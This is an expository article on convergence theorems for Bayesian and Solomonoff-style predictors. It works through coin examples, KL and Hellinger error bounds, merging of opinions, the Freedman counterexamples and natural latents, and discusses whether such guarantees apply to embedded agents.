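# Does a learned model of the world converge to the true distribution? Theorems for finite stochastic environments and their limits for embedded agents

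## What it means for a learned model to converge to the truth

Learning theory and Bayesian statistics both study a learner that watches a sequence of observations and assigns probabilities to what comes next. The learner starts with candidate descriptions of the unknown process behind the sequence, gives each some degree of belief, and shifts its belief towards the candidates that predict well. Convergence to the truth means, roughly, that the learner's probabilities end up matching the real ones. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that this happens whenever the learner's starting beliefs give a positive probability to every event whose real probability is positive. Two years later Ray Solomonoff proposed starting beliefs that give some probability to every process a computer could simulate.

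A learner modeling a coin or a die can easily include the true distribution among its hypotheses. This is much harder for a learner modeling a universe that it is a small part of, because it may be unable to store a correct description of that universe or work out what the description implies. People disagree about how useful the convergence theorems are for such a learner, partly because they use "converge" and "finite" in different senses.

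### A coin with two possible biases

Suppose a coin lands heads either 2/3 or 1/3 of the time, and the learner does not know which. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) uses this example to illustrate the choice of starting beliefs. With no reason to prefer either bias, the learner gives each a weight of 1/2.

The coin and whatever tosses it make up the environment, the random process that generates the learner's observations one symbol at a time from a finite alphabet (here, heads and tails). The true distribution, μ, gives the probability that the environment produces each sequence. If the coin is the 2/3 coin, μ gives the sequence heads, heads, tails a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/27. The hypothesis class is the set of candidate distributions to which the learner gives some weight, which here has two members. These weights are called the prior before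 any toss and the posterior after some tosses.

Bayes' rule takes the learner from one to the other. After each toss, the learner multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the result, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. Heads is twice as likely under the 2/3 coin as under the 1/3 coin, so each head doubles the odds in favour of the 2/3 coin, and each tail halves them. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails the posterior odds are

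$$\frac{(2/3)^h(1/3)^t}{(1/3)^h(2/3)^t} = 2^{\,h-t}.$$

The odds depend only on the lead of heads over tails. With the 2/3 coin, 30 tosses give on average 20 heads and 10 tails, and a lead of 10 gives odds of 1,024 to 1. The lead has a standard deviation of about 5, so odds of 30 to 1 or 30,000 to 1 would both be unremarkable. In about 2% of runs, the odds still favor the wrong coin after 30 tosses.

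To predict the next toss, the learner averages its hypotheses, weighting each by its current belief in it. This average is the mixture, written ξ. Before the first toss it gives heads a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2. After that it moves towards 2/3 as heads pull ahead:

| Lead of heads over tails | Odds for the 2/3 coin | Belief in the 2/3 coin | Probability of heads on the next toss |
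|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 0.889 | 0.630 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 0.970 | 0.657 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.666 |

The same construction works for any list of hypotheses, even an infinite one, as long as the weights add up to no more than 1. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the general form as $\xi(x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$, where $\xi(x)$ is the mixture's probability for a whole sequence $x$, $\nu$ runs over the hypotheses, and $w_\nu$ is the prior weight of each. The universal predictor developed from Solomonoff's proposal is a mixture of this kind over every computable hypothesis. It gives more weight to hypotheses with short programs. The length in bits of the shortest program for an object is the object's Kolmogorov complexity, K.

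The coin problem is realizable, meaning that the true distribution is in the hypothesis class. Game theorists call this a prior with a "grain of truth". If the coin instead landed heads 60% of the time, the learner would be misspecified, and no run of tosses could lead it to the right hypothesis. Bayes' rule only multiplies weights, so a hypothesis that starts with zero weight keeps zero weight whatever the evidence, as Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*.

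### Measuring the error

The usual penalty for a probabilistic prediction is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A learner that gives heads a probability of 2/3 has a loss of 0.405 nats if heads comes up and 1.099 nats if tails does. A learner that is certain of heads has zero loss if right and infinite loss if wrong. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the losses along a sequence add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the whole sequence.

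KL divergence is the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true. Suppose the coin is the 2/3 coin and a forecaster insists on the 1/3 coin. Compared with a forecaster who knows the truth, the mistaken one pays ln 2 more on each head and ln 2 less on each tail. On average that comes to

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\ln 2-\tfrac{1}{3}\ln 2=\tfrac{1}{3}\ln 2\approx 0.231 \text{ nats per toss.}$$

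Over 30 tosses the total is 10 ln 2, or ln 1,024. So KL divergence also measures how fast evidence builds up against a false hypothesis. A forecaster who always predicts 1/2 loses only 0.057 nats per toss and would take about four times as long to rule out. KL divergence is not symmetric, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. Predicting a fair coin with the 2/3 hypothesis loses slightly more, 0.059 nats per toss.

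For sequences, the KL divergence over $n$ symbols equals the sum of the expected divergences at each symbol. This chain rule, which the convergence proofs use heavily, lets us draw conclusions about individual predictions from a bound on the total error.

Log loss also connects these definitions to the models that people train in practice. Suppose a developer repeatedly draws an environment from the prior and generates a sequence from it. A model that reaches the lowest possible expected log loss on these sequences predicts exactly as ξ does, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. Real training stops short of that minimum. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that if the model's expected log loss exceeds that of ξ by at most η, the extra prediction error averaged over environments is also of order η. In a single environment with prior weight $w$, however,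 the extra error can be of order η/$w$. The factor 1/$w$ is only 2 for the two coins, but it is a million for an environment with a prior weight of one in a million.

### What it is that converges

In the weakest sense of convergence, the gap between the probabilities ξ and μ assign to the next symbol shrinks to zero as observations accumulate. The theorems show that this happens "with probability 1", meaning that the sequences where it fails have a combined probability of zero. For example, the 2/3 coin could land tails forever, and the learner would then become sure of the wrong coin.

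The learner's distribution merges with the true one if the two come to agree about the whole future. This means that the largest difference between their probabilities, over all events that can be defined on the infinite sequence still to come, goes to zero. Blackwell and Dubins proved their theorem for this strong sense of convergence, and QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the result, states it as agreement over the entire future path. The two coins both give every finite sequence positive probability, but, as Leike observes, they disagree completely about whether heads will make up at most half of all tosses in the long run. That event has probability 0 under the 2/3 coin and probability 1 under the 1/3 coin.

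A learner might also identify the hidden process, meaning that its posterior concentrates on the true hypothesis. In the two-coin problem, this occurs together with the other kinds of convergence. Once heads lead tails by 10, the learner's probability for the next head is within 0.0004 of the truth. It assigns probability 1,024/1,025 to the right coin and the same probability to the right long-run behaviour.

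A learner's next-symbol predictions can converge without its beliefs merging with the truth. Suppose a coin's bias can be any number between 0 and 1, and the learner starts with a uniform prior over that range. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, it predicts heads with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$, which approaches the true bias. But it never gives any single bias a positive probability. If the true bias is 2/3, the event "the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 2/3" is certain, yet the learner always gives it probability 0. Al-Najjar and Shmaya (2014), in *Learning the ergodic decomposition*, use a similar example to show that a learner can learn to predict the near future without ever merging. How much this matters depends on what the predictions are for. Noguchi (2015) notes that players in a repeated game who discount future payoffs have no use for information about the infinite future, so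 agreement about the near future is enough for them. Ehud Lehrer and Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, relax the requirement further, to near-future predictions that are accurate at almost all times, with increasingly rare exceptions.

A learner can identify the true hypothesis in the limit without making useful predictions. Al-Najjar and Shmaya describe an example in which the coin is fair and each hypothesis is a single infinite sequence of heads and tails. After every toss the learner rules out the sequences that do not fit, and its posterior converges to the true one. Its probability of heads on the next toss stays at 1/2, because half of the remaining sequences continue with heads and half with tails. Each sequence had a prior probability of zero, so the prior contained no grain of truth.

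A learner can also predict well without identifying the true model. If two factories both make coins with a bias of 2/3, the learner can't tell from any number of tosses which factory made a given coin. Its odds between the two factories stay at their prior value, but its predictions are no worse for it. This is one reason Hutter focuses on prediction rather than identification.

Guessing outcomes well is a weaker condition than any of these. Leike describes a learner that always believes a coin has a 1/4 chance of landing heads when the true chance is 1/3. It guesses tails every time, as would someone who knew the true chance, so both make the same number of mistakes even though the learner's probabilities never improve.

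### What it is that is finite

A finite alphabet means that each observation is one of a fixed, finite number of symbols. This restriction is mild because anything a computer can store can be encoded as bits, and it doesn't limit the environment that produces the symbols. For example, a machine that prints 01, then 001, then 0001, and so on uses only two symbols but has to keep a count that grows without bound.

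In an environment with finitely many world states, the current state determines the probabilities of what comes next, but infinitely many hypotheses are still possible. Al-Najjar and Shmaya give the example of an economy that is either good or bad in each period. The state persists from one period to the next with probability $p$. The learner never sees it directly, only a signal that matches it with probability $q$. There are two hidden states and two signals, but $p$ and $q$ can be any numbers above 1/2, so the possible hypotheses form a continuum. The signals are also harder to predict than the small number of states would imply, because no fixed number of recent signals contains everything relevant to the next one.

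Having finitely many hypotheses is a condition on the learner's beliefs, and it's the one the coin problem satisfies. It doesn't require a finite world, because the counting machine above is a single hypothesis, and a learner could consider only that hypothesis and one other. The size of the class affects what one can prove. With finitely many hypotheses, or an infinite list, the total KL divergence between the truth and the mixture stays below a fixed number however long the sequence runs. For a class with $d$ continuous parameters, Hutter shows that under mild conditions the total grows like $(d/2)\ln n$ after $n$ symbols, which is slow enough for the average error per symbol to go to zero.

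### A learner inside the world

In the coin problem, the learner is outside the system it studies and can be as large as it needs to be. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his head. Emmy, who is "playing real life", is inside her environment, made of the same stuff, and smaller than it. An embedded agent is an agent in Emmy's position. If it has $b$ bits of memory, it can be in only $2^b$ memory states, far fewer than the number of configurations of the world around it.

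Some researchers still regard convergence as a real guarantee. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, suggest that Solomonoff's work has solved the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend the theorem to agents that model a universe containing themselves. They show that these agents' predictions converge to the true distribution if the hypothesis class contains the true universe, and they treat meeting that condition as the difficult part.

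Demski and Garrabrant think that an agent like Emmy cannot meet the theorem's condition, because a model that fits inside her leaves out most of the world. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) reach a similar position from reinforcement learning in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They argue that an environment always has more capacity than any agent within it, so the agent should keep adapting rather than try to settle on a final answer. Nobody in this disagreement rejects the theorem, but they differ over whether its condition can hold for a learner inside the world. The agent's size alone may not settle this. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) allows that a small agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very approximately.

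Others would change the goal. Sterkenburg separates reliability, which means converging to the true probabilities, from optimality, which means never doing much worse than the best predictor in some pool. Optimality requires no assumption about where the data come from. In the coin problem, the mixture's total log loss never exceeds that of the better hypothesis by more than ln 2, or 0.693 nats, even if someone writes out the sequence by hand. Vanessa Kosoy wants more than low loss relative to a pool. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism, a framework for learners whose hypotheses all fail to describe the real world because it is too complex for them.

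## The case for convergence when the truth is among the hypotheses

Both sides accept the following theorem, which has a short proof. If a learner predicts with a mixture ξ over a finite or infinite list of hypotheses and gives the true distribution μ a prior weight $w$ greater than zero, then its total expected error over all time is at most ln(1/$w$).

### The proof

The mixture's probability for a sequence is a sum with one term per hypothesis, and none of the terms is negative. Dropping every term except the true one can only make the sum smaller. So for every sequence $x$, of any length,

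$$\xi(x)\;\ge\; w\,\mu(x).$$

Hutter calls this property dominance. Rearranging it and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{\xi(x)}\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

The left side is the learner's extra log loss on $x$ compared with a predictor that knows μ. Since it is at most ln(1/$w$) on every sequence, its average over the sequences the environment produces is also at most ln(1/$w$). That average is $D_n$, the KL divergence over $n$ symbols.

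The chain rule splits $D_n$ into one term per step, because μ($x$) and ξ($x$) are both products of next-symbol probabilities and the logarithm of their ratio is therefore a sum. If $d_t$ is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the learner's at step $t$, given the symbols so far, then $D_n=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{E}[d_t]$, where $\mathbf{E}$ averages over the pasts that the environment might have produced.

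KL divergence is not only asymmetric but can also be infinite, so the squared Hellinger distance is easier to work with:

$$h_t=\sum_{a}\left(\sqrt{\xi(a\mid \text{past})}-\sqrt{\mu(a\mid \text{past})}\right)^2,$$

where $a$ runs over the alphabet. It is 0 when the two predictions agree, and it reaches its maximum of 2 when each rules out everything that the other allows. It also never exceeds the KL divergence at the same step. To see this, take the inequality $\ln y\le y-1$ and set $y=\sqrt{\xi/\mu}$:

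$$d_t=-2\sum_a \mu\,\ln\sqrt{\xi/\mu}\;\ge\;2\sum_a\mu\left(1-\sqrt{\xi/\mu}\right)=2-2\sum_a\sqrt{\mu\,\xi}=h_t.$$

The last equality comes from multiplying out the square in the definition of $h_t$ and remembering that both sets of probabilities sum to 1. Putting the steps together,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{E}[h_t]\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{E}[d_t]\;=\;D_n\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

The right side does not grow with $n$, so the infinite sum of the $h_t$ has a finite expected value. Because this sum is non-negative and its expected value is finite, the sum itself is finite with probability 1, and its terms must then shrink to zero. So with probability 1, the learner's probability for each possible next symbol converges to the true one.

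These steps don't require the symbols to be independent, or the environment to behave tomorrow as it did yesterday (stationarity). The environment could be a coin whose bias depends on every earlier toss, or a process that drifts and never returns to an earlier state. The conditional probabilities μ($a$ | past) include any such dependence or drift, and the argument works whatever they are. But the true hypothesis must specify all of these probabilities correctly in advance. A hypothesis that is correct for the first 10,000 symbols and wrong afterwards is false, and its prior weight doesn't count towards $w$.

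### What the bound amounts to

Suppose the learner starts with 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses. The bound is then ln 1,024, or 6.93 nats, however long the learner runs. Each step at which $h_t$ exceeds 0.01 adds more than 0.01 to the bounded sum, so the expected number of such steps is at most 693. A squared distance of 0.01 is roughly the gap between a forecast of 60% and a true probability of 50%. Hellinger distance is more sensitive near the ends of the scale, so a forecast of 1% is about as far from a true probability of zero. Squaring the number of hypotheses, to just over a million, only doubles the bound.

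Even if the average is 693 errors, a few runs could have far more. Hutter cites a sharper result that limits the chance of such runs. The probability that the $h_t$ add up to more than ln(1/$w$) + $c$ is at most $e^{-c/2}$. With $c$ = 10, the learner has less than a 0.7% chance of making more than 1,693 errors of this size.

If each of the 1,024 hypotheses is a single fixed sequence of heads and tails, the learner can guess whichever symbol has more weight behind it. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, and the true sequence keeps its 1/1,024 of the original weight, so the learner makes at most ten wrong guesses.

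The bound limits how many errors the learner makes, but not when it makes them. Two hypotheses might agree on the first million symbols and then differ completely. A learner undecided between them predicts perfectly for a million steps and then makes its errors, because the earlier symbols could not distinguish the two. Whether the learner converges is therefore a separate question from how long it takes in particular kinds of environment, such as Markov chains.

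When the hypotheses form a continuum, there's usually no positive $w$ to put in the formula. After $n$ observations, though, the data usually determine a parameter to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so all the hypotheses within that distance of the truth predict about equally well. Hutter therefore replaces $w$ with their combined weight, which shrinks slowly as $n$ grows. For a coin with a true bias of 2/3 and a uniform prior over all biases, Hutter's formula gives a bound of about 3.3 nats after 1,000 tosses and 6.7 nats after a million, which is still below the bound for 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses.

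### Decisions based on the predictions

Someone who uses the forecasts to decide things will care about the cost of the decisions more than about log loss. Hutter considers a learner that picks an option at each step and suffers a loss between 0 and 1, depending on the option and on the symbol that then appears. The options do not influence the environment. The learner always picks the option with the lowest expected loss according to ξ. Write $L_\xi$ for its total expected loss, and $L_\mu$ for that of someone who chooses in the same way but knows μ. Hutter proves that

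$$\sqrt{L_\xi}\;\le\;\sqrt{L_\mu}+\sqrt{2\ln(1/w)}.$$

With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, the last term is 3.72, which gives these limits:

| Loss of someone who knows μ | Most the learner can lose | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 100 | 188 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 1,249 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 10,759 | 7.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,007,460 | 0.7% |

The learner's excess loss can keep growing, roughly with the square root of the unavoidable loss, but its share of the total loss goes to zero. If a predictor that knows the true distribution would lose only a finite amount, the learner also loses only a finite amount. Hutter adds that any predictor with a smaller loss than the mixture in one environment of the class must have a larger loss in another.

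### From the next symbol to the whole future

The proof so far covers predictions one symbol ahead. Blackwell and Dubins's 1962 theorem extends the result to merging. It requires absolute continuity, which means that ξ gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under μ. A learner with a grain of truth always satisfies this condition, because dominance holds for events as well as for finite sequences. For example, an event with probability 0.3 under μ has probability at least 0.3$w$ under ξ.

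QuantEcon proves the theorem with likelihood ratios. When the truth has a positive prior weight, the same argument can run on its posterior weight instead. Call this $W_n$ after $n$ symbols; it equals $w\,\mu(x)/\xi(x)$. Judged by the learner's own probabilities, the expected value of $W$ after the next observation is always its present value, which makes it a martingale. Since $W_n$ also stays between 0 and 1, a standard theorem guarantees that it settles down to some limit $W_\infty$. Now let $\delta_n$ be the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any future event. It satisfies

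$$\delta_n=\frac{\mathbf{E}_\xi\big[\,|W_\infty-W_n|\,\big|\,\text{past}\,\big]}{2\,W_n}.$$

The numerator is how much the learner expects its belief in the truth to change from now on, and it goes to zero because $W_n$ converges. Intuitively, if ξ and μ gave some future event very different probabilities, then learning whether the event happened would shift the learner's belief in μ, so that belief would not yet have settled. The denominator stays away from zero because data generated by the true hypothesis rarely reduce its posterior weight by much. The chance that this weight ever falls to a hundredth of its prior value is at most 1%. The limit of $W_n$ need not be 1. For the two factories with identical coins, $W_n$ stays at $w$, and the learner's distribution still merges with the truth.

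Absolute continuity can also hold when no hypothesis has a positive weight, and it can hold between two observers, neither of whom knows the truth. QuantEcon simulates a skeptic who at first gives heads a probability of 0.11 and an optimist who gives it 0.89, both of whom spread their beliefs over every possible bias. After 600 tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about 0.01. The largest difference in their probabilities for events over the whole future has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23, so agreement about the long run comes much more slowly. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't cover this run, because both observers gave zero probability to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65. They still come to agree, by a different theorem about smooth priors, but neither observer's beliefs merge with the true distribution.

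Two people's beliefs can also move apart for a while and still merge. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart describe two people who give a claim probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Someone is about to toss a fair coin that has nothing to do with the claim. Both people give a probability of 1/2 to the event that the coin lands heads and the claim is true, or the coin lands tails and the claim is false. When the coin lands heads, their probabilities for that event move to 0.1 and 0.9, though neither has made a mistake. Nielsen and Stewart also weaken Blackwell and Dubins's assumption of absolute continuity. They show that each person must then be certain that the two will either reach consensus or polarize in the limit, but need not be certain of consensus.

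Kalai and Lehrer (1992), in *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*, studied less demanding versions of merging, motivated in part by convergence to equilibrium in infinite games. Weak merging requires only that the two distributions come to agree about the next observation. When the truth has positive weight, the Hellinger bound implies weak merging and also limits the number of large errors. Weak merging can also occur without absolute continuity, as it does for the learner with a uniform prior over a coin's bias.

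Merging doesn't strictly require a true distribution. *Convergence of opinions* (Vovk, 2023) proves that when two forecasters keep publishing probabilities for the infinite future, either the data discredit at least one of them or their forecasts converge.

### The objection that most priors never merge

The economists Ronald Miller and Chris Sanchirico accepted the mathematics of merging but doubted that it explains much. They were criticizing Kalai and Lehrer's argument that players in a repeated game will learn to predict each other's play, and so reach an equilibrium, if their beliefs satisfy absolute continuity.

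Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, use bets to give another proof of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. Suppose one person is sure that a coin lands heads 2/3 of the time and another is sure that it lands heads 1/3 of the time. They bet 3 dollars on every toss, with the first person always taking heads. Each expects to gain a dollar per toss. By the law of large numbers, each is certain of coming out ahead in the long run, which the other considers impossible. The same construction works for any two people who keep disagreeing by some fixed amount, however complicated the events they disagree about. Lasting disagreement therefore implies disagreement about what is possible, which absolute continuity forbids. Miller and Sanchirico conclude that someone who assumes absolute continuity has more or less assumed convergence.

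Assuming a grain of truth is more demanding than intuitions from finite cases suggest. With six possible outcomes, an open-minded person can give each of them some probability. But there are uncountably many infinite sequences of heads and tails, and no distribution can give them all a positive probability. Even the seemingly neutral belief that every toss is a fair coin flip implies certainty that the frequency of heads will approach 1/2. Similarly, there are uncountably many distributions over sequences, and a prior can give positive weight to only a countable list of them. Miller and Sanchirico object that a learner who has the right list already knows a great deal.

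In a second paper, *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, Miller and Sanchirico (1997) argue that failure to merge is the normal case. They represent all possible sequences as an infinite tree with a node for each finite history. Choosing a prior is equivalent to choosing next-symbol probabilities at every node, so they draw a prior at random by drawing these probabilities at random. Along each path through the tree, either the probabilities must stay spread out rather than concentrate on particular values, or those far apart on the path must be almost independent and continue to vary. Under these conditions, whatever the true distribution is, a randomly drawn prior has probability zero of merging with it, even weakly. Two priors drawn independently also have probability zero of merging with each other.

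Two of their examples show what "typical" means here. In one, each person in the population is certain that a coin has a particular bias, and the biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance of drawing the person with the right bias is zero, and nobody else ever learns anything. In the other, each person's probability of heads at every node is either 1/3 or 2/3, chosen by a separate coin flip. Even if the truth has the same form, such a person is wrong at about half of all nodes forever.

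Neither population contains anyone who learns from experience. In the first, forecasts don't respond to the data, and in the second they respond with no pattern. The theorem doesn't cover observers who hold various smooth priors over a coin's bias, because their forecasts all converge to the same value on any path where the frequency of heads converges. So the result is weak evidence that real learners fail to converge. It does support Miller and Sanchirico's narrower claim that learning comes from the structure the prior assumes, not from Bayes' rule alone. They wanted economists to take that structure from experiments on human behaviour. Solomonoff proposed taking it from computability, which does give a countable list.

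### Doob's guarantee and Freedman's counterexamples

Statisticians study a related question, whether the posterior identifies the true distribution. Suppose the observations are independent draws from one unknown distribution, such as rolls of a loaded die, and the prior is spread over a continuum of candidates. The prior is consistent at a candidate if, when that candidate is the true distribution, the posterior almost surely concentrates in smaller and smaller neighbourhoods around it.

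In 1949 Joseph Doob proved that, under mild conditions, every prior is consistent at almost every candidate. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) gives a short proof, which treats the true candidate as drawn from the prior and the data as generated from that candidate. The learner's estimate of any feature of the candidate is then a martingale, so it converges to the estimate someone would make after seeing the entire infinite sequence of data. The long-run frequencies in that sequence identify the candidate exactly, so the learner's estimate converges to the correct value with probability 1.

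The weak point is "almost every", because the prior defines it. The candidates for which learning fails have a combined prior probability of zero, so the learner is certain that the truth is not one of them. In *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963), David Freedman calls Doob's result completely satisfactory if nature draws the truth at random from a known law that serves as the prior. If the truth is instead a fixed unknown fact and the statistician chose the prior for convenience, it is important to know where the method fails.

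Freedman showed that when each observation has finitely many possible values, a prior is consistent at a distribution exactly when it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of that distribution. A statistician who spreads some belief over all possible loadings of a six-sided die will therefore learn the true one. This condition is not enough when observations can take infinitely many values. For any true distribution that gives positive probability to infinitely many values, and any false distribution, Freedman constructs a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, yet its posterior converges to the false one on almost every sequence of data. In the example that Diaconis and Freedman recount, the data come from a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4 and the posterior converges to one with parameter 3/4.

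Freedman's explanation is that the learner has seen only finitely many values but must draw conclusions about all possible values, so a strong prior bias about the rare ones can outweigh the data. For example, a candidate distribution can match the truth almost perfectly on the common values but give zero probability to everything above a million. This candidate is close to the truth, but the first observation above a million eliminates it. A prior can concentrate the probability it assigns near the truth on such candidates, and the data then eliminate them one after another.

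This doesn't contradict the central theorem, because Freedman's learner gives no weight to the true distribution itself, only to its neighbourhoods, and those contain too little that predicts well. The size of the alphabet doesn't matter to the dominance argument, which also works for an infinite one. The finite-alphabet result covers only a learner that assumes independent tosses, and without that assumption a learner can fail even with two symbols. Freedman's learner could be watching an ordinary coin and recording how many tosses it takes to get each head, a number that follows a geometric distribution. It sees only heads and tails, but its prior covers every possible distribution of waiting times, and it becomes certain that a coin with a 1/4 chance of heads has a 3/4 chance.

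How worrying this is depends on whether anyone would use such a prior. Freedman built his to fail, and Diaconis and Freedman report that Bayesians objected that nobody would adopt one like it. Diaconis and Freedman responded with a prior that a practising Bayesian had proposed for estimating a quantity from measurements whose errors are symmetric but otherwise unknown. For some error distributions, the estimate keeps swinging between two wrong values, one on either side of the true one. The ordinary average of the measurements would have converged to the true value. Freedman had also shown by 1965 that, with infinitely many possible values, the combinations of prior and truth for which learning succeeds are negligible in a topological sense. Like Miller and Sanchirico's result, this measures how common failure is among all conceivable priors, not among the priors that people choose. Freedman's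 1963 paper describes priors that limit the prejudice about rare values and are consistent at every candidate. One way to build such a prior is to break a stick of length 1 at random again and again, and use the lengths of the successive pieces as the probabilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Diaconis and Freedman also connect consistency to merging. Under mild continuity conditions, a prior is consistent at every candidate exactly when someone with any other prior can be sure that the two priors' predictions about the future will come to agree. This kind of agreement is weaker than Blackwell and Dubins's because it ignores differences too fine for any finite set of measurements to detect.

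### Agreeing on predictions while using different variables

Two models can make identical predictions and still differ internally. One person might explain a run of coin tosses by the coin's bias, and another by the bias together with the factory that made the coin, yet both would make the same forecasts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her hidden variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

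Wentworth and Lorell require both Alice's and Bob's variables to satisfy mediation, which means that the hidden variable accounts for everything linking $X_1$ and $X_2$, so the two are independent once its value is known. Alice's variable also needs redundancy, which means that $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine it on their own. A variable with both properties is a natural latent. They prove that Alice's guarantee holds for every mediating variable Bob might use if and only if her variable is a natural latent.

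If Alice's variable is natural, she can compute it from $X_1$ or from $X_2$, and the two answers always match. Given the value of Bob's variable, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so the two answers are too, and independent quantities can always match only if they are constant. Bob's value therefore determines Alice's. For the other direction, Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his hidden variable, since it trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable must then be a function of $X_1$, and by the same reasoning it must be a function of $X_2$, which is redundancy.

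Exact redundancy is rare, so the approximate version of the theorem matters more in practice. Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always give the same answer, except when the bias is close to 1/2. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's answer. Their theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits. Their physical example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, which can be measured from any sizeable portion of the gas. Widely separated portions are roughly independent once the temperature is known.

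For the coin that lands heads either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, the bias is nearly a natural latent between two long batches of tosses, because either batch alone identifies it almost certainly. Alice can therefore recover the bias from any model Bob has that makes the same predictions as hers and accounts for the link between the batches. But no batch of tosses identifies the factory that made the coin, so the factory fails the redundancy condition, and Bob's model may have no counterpart to it.

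Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes exact agreement on observables, whereas the convergence theorems show only that predictions get closer and closer together. The theorem also doesn't apply to pairs of observations that have no natural latent, such as two single tosses of the coin. The tosses are correlated because both depend on the bias, but neither comes close to revealing it.

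## How wide the set of hypotheses can be made

The convergence theorem assumes that the true distribution is on the learner's list, and Solomonoff proposed listing every distribution that a computer could calculate. A program is a finite string of bits, so there are only countably many, and each can have a positive weight. The list includes the 2/3 coin, the digits of π, and any weather simulation that someone could in principle write. Hutter considers it the largest class that matters from a computational point of view, and adds that a physical system outside it would overturn the Church–Turing thesis, which in its physical form claims that a computer can calculate whatever nature does.

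### Building the mixture

The construction starts with a universal computer, which can run any program. It reads its program one bit at a time and prints symbols that it cannot erase. No complete program is the beginning of another, so programs need no separate marker to show where they end.

This last condition is what makes the weights work. Imagine feeding the machine fair coin flips instead of a program. The flips spell out a particular 10-bit program with probability 1/1,024, and a particular program of $\ell$ bits with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Two different programs can't both appear at the start of the same run of flips, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. They can therefore serve as prior weights. Each hypothesis ν gets the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes it, and the mixture is

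$$\xi_U(x)=\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

Rathmanner and Hutter trace the two ideas behind this formula to Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and William of Occam, who preferred the simplest.

However, some programs eventually stop printing symbols, even if they keep running, and no general method can filter them out. Leonid Levin therefore extended the list to include semimeasures, whose probabilities for the next symbol may sum to less than 1. The shortfall is the probability that no further symbol appears. The convergence proof still holds, because the shortfall only makes the Hellinger distance smaller relative to the KL divergence.

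*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) describes an equivalent construction. The universal machine reads an endless sequence of coin flips as input, and $M(x)$ is the probability that its output begins with $x$. This agrees with $\xi_U(x)$ up to a constant factor. The construction already includes random processes, because a program for the 2/3 coin can read further flips from the input and convert them into tosses of that coin.

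A learner with this prior can become confident of a strict generalization, such as "every raven is black", which a learner with a uniform prior over a coin's bias never can. Hutter illustrates the problem with ravens. If there are a million ravens and a learner with the uniform prior has seen a thousand, all black, it gives a probability of 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1%, to all million being black. If the population is infinite, the probability is zero however many black ravens the learner sees. A prior that puts half its weight on "every raven is black" and spreads the rest uniformly gives that hypothesis a probability of 1,001/1,002 after the same thousand. The universal prior gives positive weight to this generalization and to every other one that a program can express.

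### The bound for computable environments

The true distribution now has a weight of at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Putting this into the bound ln(1/$w$) from the dominance proof gives

$$D_n\;\le\;K(\mu)\ln 2$$

for every computable μ and every length $n$, and the expected total of the $h_t$ can't exceed the same limit. If the shortest program for the environment is 1,000 bits long, the learner's total expected extra log loss is at most 693 nats, however long it runs. The expected number of steps with a squared Hellinger distance above 0.01 is at most 69,300. Whether a bound like this says anything within a lifetime depends on how long the program for the real environment is.

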